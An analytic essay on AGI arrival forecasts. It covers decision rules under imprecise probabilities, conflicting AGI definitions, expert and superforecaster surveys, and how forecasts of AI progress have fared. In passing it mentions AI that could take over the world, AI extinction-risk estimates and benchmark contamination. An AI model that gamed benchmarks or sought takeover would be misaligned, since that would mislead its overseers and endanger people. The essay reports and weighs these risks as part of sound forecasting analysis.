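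Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that this rule escapes his argument, but added that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White shows how. Suppose someone who knows whether AGI will arrive by 2040 writes the true statement, "AGI by 2040" or "no AGI by 2040", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. They hide which side is heads and toss the coin. Before anyone sees the result, a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails is worth $2.50. If the coin shows "AGI by 2040", it has landed heads only if that statement is true, so the credence in heads changes from 50% to the range for AGI by 2040, which is 5% to 77%. If it shows the other statement, the range is 23% to 95%. In both cases the bet's worst expected value is negative, so a person who follows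 the worst-case rule would refuse the bet after seeing the coin. That person would therefore pay up to $2.50 to place the bet without looking.

Mahtani (2016) objects in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that the worst-case reply assumes people can predict their own choices. Someone with a wide range might pay $45 one day for a ticket worth $100 if AGI arrives by 2040, and refuse the same ticket the next day on a whim. Mahtani regards this instability as typical of people with imprecise credences. They can't plan around their choice on Bet B if they can't predict it.

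*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people who use ranges of probability can make reasonable sequences of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same trouble arises whenever people choose repeatedly between goods they can't compare, and few would conclude from this that all goods must be comparable.

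Elga's argument gives governments a good reason to consider policies together. Suppose one programme helps only if AGI arrives early and another only if it arrives late. A ministry with a wide range of probabilities could justify rejecting each, even if the two together would be worthwhile whatever happened. It can avoid Mahtani's problem by approving both in one budget, because it then doesn't have to predict its later decisions.

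### Preparing now or waiting

A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to settle a decision. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 5%, a range of 10% to 80% supports it as clearly as any single number in that range would. When the threshold falls inside the range, the choice depends on the decision rule.

Suppose preparing for AGI involves a loss of 4 units but reduces the damage if AGI arrives early from 20 units to 6. The total loss with preparation is then 10 units if AGI arrives early and 4 if it doesn't. The last two columns give the expected loss at each end of the range.

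| | AGI early | AGI late or never | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 77% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 10 | 4 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Wait | 20 | 0 | 1.0 | 15.4 |

Preparing has the lower expected loss when the probability of early arrival is above about 29%, so the committee is split.

The worst-case rule favours preparing, because the highest expected loss from preparing is 8.6, compared with 15.4 from waiting. Only the upper end of the range affects this result, so one member with a high estimate can determine the whole group's choice. A government that followed the rule would have to defend that member's estimate in public, and Narayanan and Kapoor think speculative forecasts can't provide that kind of justification. The rule would favour waiting, however, if preparing led to a loss of 16 whatever happened.

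Robust satisficing sets a limit on the loss the decision-maker could tolerate, then selects the option that stays within that limit over the largest part of the probability range. If the limit is an expected loss of 9, preparing is acceptable across the whole range, from 5% to 77%, while waiting is acceptable only up to 45%. If the limit is 3, preparing is never acceptable and waiting is acceptable up to 15%, so the rule selects waiting. The rule uses the whole range, but changing the limit can reverse the answer.

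### RAND's advice on using forecasts

Sarma and colleagues recommend something close to robust satisficing in their RAND review of AGI forecasting. They advise governments to look for strategies that work reasonably well in many plausible futures. Language models wrote most of the review's text, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.

They rate how robust signals are, meaning how consistent and independent the signals are. Trends in computing power, investment in AI and the shift towards earlier forecasts get a high rating. Predictions of a specific date get a low rating because they have no track record and depend heavily on uncertain inputs.

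One of their main complaints is that the tests used to measure AI progress quickly become less informative. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, close to the 90% of human experts. Later models' scores clustered just below 90%, so the test could hardly distinguish them. Researchers also found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. OpenAI also paid for a difficult mathematics test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced its new model's results. Such flaws in testing make it harder to judge how surprising a high score would be if AGI were far away, which widens the range of reasonable likelihood ratios.

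Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that companies planned around. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon may similarly attract money and researchers.

Sarma and colleagues therefore advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, including some in which advanced AI arrives early. They recommend investing now in what would be useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and independent testing of AI systems. Other measures should depend on different kinds of evidence. Security rules should take effect when an AI system demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if nobody has released the system. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses are visible, but governments need to build the programmes beforehand.

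They also want planners to agree in advance on signs that should make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Anthropic's own figure for the second sign had reached 26% by August 2026, so it may not be far off there, depending on how people measure it.

These triggers should prompt a review, and Sarma and colleagues warn against tying them to a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. In Bayesian terms, a good trigger has a high likelihood ratio in favour of AGI being near. Passing exams turned out to be a poor trigger, because many people came to think that AI could do it while still far from AGI.

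Planning by scenario reduces the need for exact probabilities, but planners still have to judge which scenarios are plausible enough to include and how to divide a limited budget among them. Sarma and colleagues also admit that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready.

### One wide distribution

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord accepts that nobody can predict precisely when transformative AI will arrive, but he still uses ordinary probabilities. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

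Ord's main reason for favoring wide ranges is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of the experts who disagree with them are wrong. Many of those experts have wide distributions themselves. Kokotajlo, for example, thought before his group's November update that 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord also thinks people hear a single date as a promise and will dismiss the forecasters when it passes.

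Ord warns officials against choosing whichever date they like from the plausible range, and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until it is too late. He wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving sooner. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, although work done now may be worth more because fewer people are doing it.

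A wide distribution is still precise in the sense Elga requires, because it gives an exact probability to arrival by any date. Someone who applied Ord's 20% to the choice between preparing and waiting would wait, because they would expect to lose 5.2 units by preparing and 4 by waiting. The worst-case rule, applied to the range of 5% to 77%, favoured preparing. With that range, the book would keep anywhere from 23% to 95% of its value, and its author would need another rule to decide whether to write it.

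## What counts as the arrival of advanced AI

A forecast needs a clearly defined event, whether it gives a single probability, a range or a wide distribution, and some forecasts of AGI don't have one. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could grade the prediction a year later. Most other forecasters define their event, but they choose different ones, and their dates range from 2027 to 2116.

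### Every task or every occupation

The 2116 date comes from the same survey as the much better-known date of 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 AI researchers from October 2023. The team invited about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 15% took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, the team paid respondents and kept the invitation vague to avoid drawing replies mainly from people with strong views about AI risk.

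Some researchers answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answered one about the full automation of labour, which exists when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions included an instruction to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

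| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in 2022 survey | 50% date in 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

The forecast date for every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The date for occupations moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but it had moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, so it ended up only 20 years earlier than in 2016.

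An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The second event should then be at least as probable by any given year as the first. But a curve with a constant yearly chance, drawn through the two 2023 dates for occupations, gives only

1 − 2^(−24/93) ≈ 16%

by 2047, when the probability for tasks is 50%. Grace and colleagues assigned questions at random, so the gap can't come from optimists answering one and pessimists the other.

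Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires economic deployment. The wording of the question excluded deployment, though respondents may have ignored that instruction. Also, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This difference could explain the whole gap only if respondents gave about a two-thirds chance to a disruption that prevents full automation by 2047, which seems far too high.

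The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation for the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, people estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then thought of a job that would be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures nothing in particular. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap.

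A smaller change in wording also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the probability of arrival within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For AI that can do every task, the first group's 50% date was 34 years away (2057) and the second group's was 17 years away (2040). Sarma and colleagues put such effects at 10 to 15 years. Either way, the effect is about as large as the 13-year shift between surveys. The shift is still informative, because both surveys mixed the two wordings, and even 2057 is earlier than the combined result from 2022.

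The figure of 2047 also depends on how the researchers processed the answers. They fitted a curve to each person's three estimates and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. An average of 50% could come from half the respondents saying 10% and the other half 90%, so it doesn't mean that the typical respondent was undecided.

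These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but this finding is about policy and doesn't give a date for the arrival of advanced AI.

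### Replacing AGI with a test

Forecasting websites need questions that someone can settle, so they replace the term AGI with a list of tests. In Metaculus's question on human-machine parity, a machine must outscore at least two of three graduate students, from physics, mathematics and computer science, in a two-hour exam. Forecasters gave a combined 96% probability that this would happen before 2040. The site's main question about general AI asks when someone will announce a system that passes several tests, including physically assembling a model car. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median forecast for this question fell from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. Grace and colleagues give 2031 as the 2025 figure.

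People can check these events, but they are not quite what most people care about. A system could pass the exam and still be unable to manage a project for a month, so the parity question may date AGI too early. The other question could date it too late, since a system that does almost all office work might fail the test because nobody has trained it to build model cars.

Anyone who wants to use the 96% therefore has to estimate how likely it is that a system able to pass the exam also amounts to AGI:

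P(AGI by 2040) = P(pass) × P(AGI | pass) + P(no pass) × P(AGI | no pass)

Suppose AGI is impossible without a pass, and two people accept the Metaculus forecast of a 96% chance of a pass. If one gives AGI by 2040 an 80% chance given a pass and the other gives it 30%, their overall probabilities of AGI by 2040 are 77% and 29%, so only the first thinks it is more likely than not. Metaculus forecasters' record on other questions is evidence about the 96%, but it is little help in estimating the chance of AGI given a pass.

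### Letting a panel decide

The Forecasting Research Institute settles some of its vaguer questions by a vote. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025, and its members answer a new set of questions every month and explain their reasoning. The panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy research, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most questions are about things that someone will measure anyway, such as electricity use.

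One question in the first round described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, in terms much like those Karger and colleagues put to economists. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The experts predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress. The institute's report then stated that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

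Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that these were different things, and titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, set out why. A share of votes isn't a probability, just as someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. If p is a person's credence in rapid progress, the share of the panel they should expect to choose it is

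expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where a is the share that would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and b is the share that would choose it anyway. With titotal's figures of 23% for p, 90% for a and 20% for b, the expected share is 36%. This is also the best answer to give, because the institute scores answers by squared error.

The same formula shows that the published 23% is a poor guide to respondents' credence in rapid progress. A person who answered 23% and had those expectations about the panel would have a credence of only 4%. Their credence would be 23% only if they expected the panel to be unanimous and correct.

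titotal doubts that many panellists did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it, so nobody knows how many people answered the question as written. Bouchard had a separate objection, that even the slow scenario included household robots able to load a dishwasher. That may have led people to expect more progress than they would have otherwise.

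The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panellists. It defended the design by saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, so nobody could score a direct question. Ezra Karger, of the institute, added that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted that this was fair. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and then asking about the vote as well. This seems clearly better, since the institute would learn what people believe and still have an answer it could score.

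The Forecasting Research Institute again relied on a vote in spring 2026. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI arrives when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. The system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Under a different standard in a footnote, the system must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

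The experts' median date for AI that can do 90% of office tasks was 2050, assuming that it happens before 2100. Oddly, Grace's survey gave an earlier date, 2047, for AI that can do every task, including physical ones, which is much harder. The panel's definition also requires a product on sale and a majority vote, and its respondents were different people, which could explain part of the gap. But the panel answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress, which should have made its date earlier. Definitions therefore can't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues reach the same conclusion, noting that people in the same organisation who look at the same data often disagree about dates.

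### Whether AGI has already arrived

In September 2026, the debate over how to define AGI turned to whether it had already arrived. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed people to the AGI era on 3 September after the company released its model GPT-6 Astra. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. It was his second such announcement that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang has an obvious interest in the claim, and Kanchwala, in *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, reports that he also mentioned the Nvidia hardware used to train the model.

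Other people disagreed, some of them at OpenAI. Shortly before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term. 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, published the same week, reports that OpenAI executives considered the company 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI has already arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Australian specialists also rejected the claim.

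The strongest evidence for Brockman and Huang was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the model must work out the aim and rules of an unfamiliar environment. The model achieved this with OpenAI software that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It scored 62.7% with the standard software of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. ARC Prize called the model important progress towards generality but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

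吴 accepts both scores as real, but considers the lower one a measure of the model and the higher one a measure of a system built around it. The higher score seems more relevant to forecasting what AI can do in the world, since people use AI systems with memory and tools. GPT-6 Astra's weaker results on other tests are harder to dismiss. It scored 97.6% on a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work.

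OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Those last two scores make it doubtful that GPT-6 Astra meets even this definition, and it falls well short of the LEAP standard. It is much better suited to an exam like the one in Metaculus's parity question. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term AGI was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has shifted. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects no visible turning point because he thinks AGI would blend smoothly into existing growth.

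### More likely than not by 2040

The table compares these events at roughly the same date. The figures for tasks and occupations come from smooth curves through the survey's published points. The LEAP figure is the experts' 80% chance of AGI before 2100 multiplied by the 25% chance they gave of AGI arriving in 2039 or earlier if it happens.

| Event | Probability by about 2040 |
|---|---|
| AGI, according to Brockman and Huang | Already here |
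| A machine passes Metaculus's parity exam | 96% |
| A company would choose automated AI researchers over the best human team (Lifland and colleagues) | Above 50% |
| A system passes the tests in Metaculus's main AGI question | Above 50% |
| Machines could do every task | About 38% |
| Most of the LEAP panel agrees that AGI exists | About 20% |
| Machines could do every occupation | About 12% |

If one accepts the forecasts, the claim that advanced AI will more likely than not arrive by 2040 is therefore true for some of these events and false for others. The Bayesian argument for preparing must use the probability and the consequences of the same event. It would be a mistake to combine the 96% from the exam with the consequences of machines replacing every worker. Sceptics can mix up events too. GPT-6 Astra's poor score on office work counts against Huang's claim, but it is much weaker evidence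 against a forecast that AI will automate AI research.

Averaging the rows doesn't solve the problem, because an average has some meaning only when the rows describe almost the same event. The questions about tasks and occupations do, and their answers differ mostly because of how people responded to the wording. Giving the two versions equal weight puts the probability by 2047 at about 33%. But Huang and the LEAP panel mean different things by AGI, and no future evidence will show which of them used the word correctly, so an average of their probabilities would not be the probability of any event.

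## How accurate AI forecasts have been

Researchers have been predicting dates for advances in AI since the 1950s. Many of those dates have passed, so forecasters have a track record, even though nobody can yet check their predicted dates for AGI.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of AI within a generation. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists all of these beside Good's forecast. It has no category for predictions that came true, so it can't be used to estimate how often early researchers were wrong.

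Karnofsky relied on a review of this period by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, which found that later writers often exaggerated the early excitement. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they wrote, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. AI Impacts later traced this similarity to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so their paper isn't good evidence that expertise makes no difference.

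The famous early forecasts overestimated AI progress, but since 2021 most forecasters have underestimated it, at least on tests of what AI systems can do. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters greatly underestimated progress, and they did so again in a second contest for 2023. AI experts underestimated progress even more than the professional forecasters did.

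### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough test of AI forecasters so far is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tournament for the wide spread of its risk estimates.

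Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Later, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of argument and revision. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the whole process.

The organisers paid for accuracy. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers. They also awarded prizes for good written explanations, which gave people a reason to share their best arguments.

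Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a summary written with the institute, that the superforecasters' median date for the arrival of "advanced AI" was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. To count, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against a questioner trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game quickly. Both groups also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and 75% by 2100. The AI experts gave 9% and 87%, but only five of them answered.

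Some of these beliefs are inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, although they had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The survey's demanding definition of AGI may explain that gap, but not why the same group gave a 3.8% chance of economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 and only a 3% chance by 2100.

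The groups disagreed far more about risk than about arrival. The table shows their median estimates, as reported by Hadshar. Extinction here includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (about 30) |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
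| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The people who did best at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well someone predicts other people's answers, gave even lower figures. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. This would support the low estimates if people who are good at predicting others' answers were also good at predicting the distant future, but nobody has shown that they are. Superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They form a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity more than insight.

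### Why the two sides did not converge

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament's designers expected experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill to combine into agreed estimates. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion barely moved either group. Superforecasters' estimates of the date of advanced AI did converge, with the standard deviation falling by 38%, but the spread among the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%.

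Several participants offered explanations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Feedback from teammates often took more than a week to arrive, and by then people had forgotten their own reasoning. Teams consisted of a dozen or so mostly anonymous users exchanging hasty notes. One participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

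The make-up of the groups may also have affected their forecasts. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with AI risk. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. So the 3% is the view of a small, self-selected group, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

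### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute published its grading that year and summarised it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the results concerned AI's performance on tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome, and the last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

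| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | |

The results surprised both groups, the superforecasters much more than the experts. The likelihood ratios in the last column measure how far someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should have shifted towards the experts' view of AI progress. The olympiad result alone would raise that person's credence in the experts' view from 50% to 79%. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, which would raise it to 98%. But all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the right figure is probably much closer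 to 79%.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over the whole set of questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Experts did worse on climate technology, where they overestimated progress by more than superforecasters did. Facilities for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

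In each of these cases the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did. The experts' forecasts were more accurate when a technology advanced quickly and less accurate when it advanced slowly. Their better results on AI are therefore weaker evidence that they understood AI, because a general tendency to expect progress would have produced the same pattern.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the extended trend. Members of the public did far worse than either group, with accuracy equivalent to the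 3rd percentile of participants, so effort and skill did improve the forecasts.

The institute had hoped to learn whether people who made accurate short-range forecasts held a particular view of the long-range risks, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of each risk by 2100 were all close to zero.

### Forecasts from people who expected fast progress

The scenario *AI 2027*, among the most dramatic forecasts, predicted faster progress than has occurred, although most forecasters may have erred by expecting too little. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace they had described (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

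The predictions behind this average varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. But in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the actual best score was only 74.5%. Progress on the length of coding tasks AI could complete ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the graph that the group had published, which contained an error.

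AI 2027, published in April 2025, predicted that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a later date than this calculation gives because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. They were grading their own work and had to estimate some of the quantities, including how much AI speeds up software research. Still, the scenario's predicted pace was off by about a third or less, which was closer than most other forecasts of that period, though many readers had taken it for science fiction.

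A larger group of forecasters who expected fast progress also predicted benchmark results well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
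|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

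Even these people expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned, partly because they started from an out-of-date figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast one year's benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. So we can't tell whose arrival date to trust from how well they forecast those scores. Someone can forecast the scores correctly and still think that high scores are little evidence of how close AI is to doing everything.

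Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, made the broadest comparison, covering the eighteen months to October 2026. Todd judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast progress well.

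Several recent forecasts underestimated AI progress. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Median forecasts ranged from 3 hours for the public to 3.5 hours for superforecasters. AI systems reached 3 hours in April. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, whose 2025 article had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

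Todd's verdict on company leaders is harder to accept. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September, and only one, an olympiad gold medal, had come true on time. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, and five is a tiny sample. Much of the disagreement is about grading, since the site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss and Todd counts it as nearly right. Todd's method is more useful for someone choosing when to prepare, but it would count a forecast like Musk's as nearly right only if the event happened soon after the predicted date.

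Sceptics emphasise that AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected this.

### Two Millennium Prize problems

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, 277 experts on the LEAP panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

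In September 2026, a year after the panel answered, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November.

One event that was given a 10% probability is only weak evidence of a bad forecast. The second proof adds less evidence than an independent event would, because an AI system that can solve one of these problems is much more likely to solve another. Comparing the panel's forecasts with the human record is more informative. If mathematicians kept solving one problem every 25 years on average, and AI substantially helped with the next one, the chance of a solution within t years would be 1 − e^(−t/25).

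| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| One solution every 25 years | 9% | 19% | 46% |

The experts' forecasts for the first five years were about what this calculation gives, as if they expected AI not to make mathematicians any faster. Many of those with low forecasts cited the historical rate. They also cited the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award, and thought this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. Some of them may therefore have thought a proof was more likely than their forecasts suggest.

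In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important open problem in mathematics. The prize rules don't explain the error in this earlier forecast. Todd himself put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Some experts were more surprised than others. A quarter of the LEAP panel gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while the most doubtful quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts cited olympiad medals and a public statement from Google DeepMind that it was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts replied that olympiad questions can be solved with known techniques but a Millennium problem needs new concepts, which they wrongly doubted language models could supply.

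Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings. The leaders were closer than the panel to the actual outcome on mathematics.

### Do these errors discredit low estimates of catastrophe?

These errors clearly count against forecasts of slow progress in AI capabilities. A superforecaster who in 2022 gave AI a 2% chance of winning olympiad gold by mid-2025, and expected advanced AI in 2060, was probably using the same picture of AI progress for both forecasts. Forecasters have also erred in the same direction for five years, across contests with different participants. Anyone who still relies on the 2060 date should explain why they trust it more than the forecasts that failed.

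The 0.38% estimate of extinction risk depends both on whether AI arrives and on what happens afterwards. Hadshar reports a follow-up survey that helps to separate the two.

| | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (about 20) |
|---|---|---|
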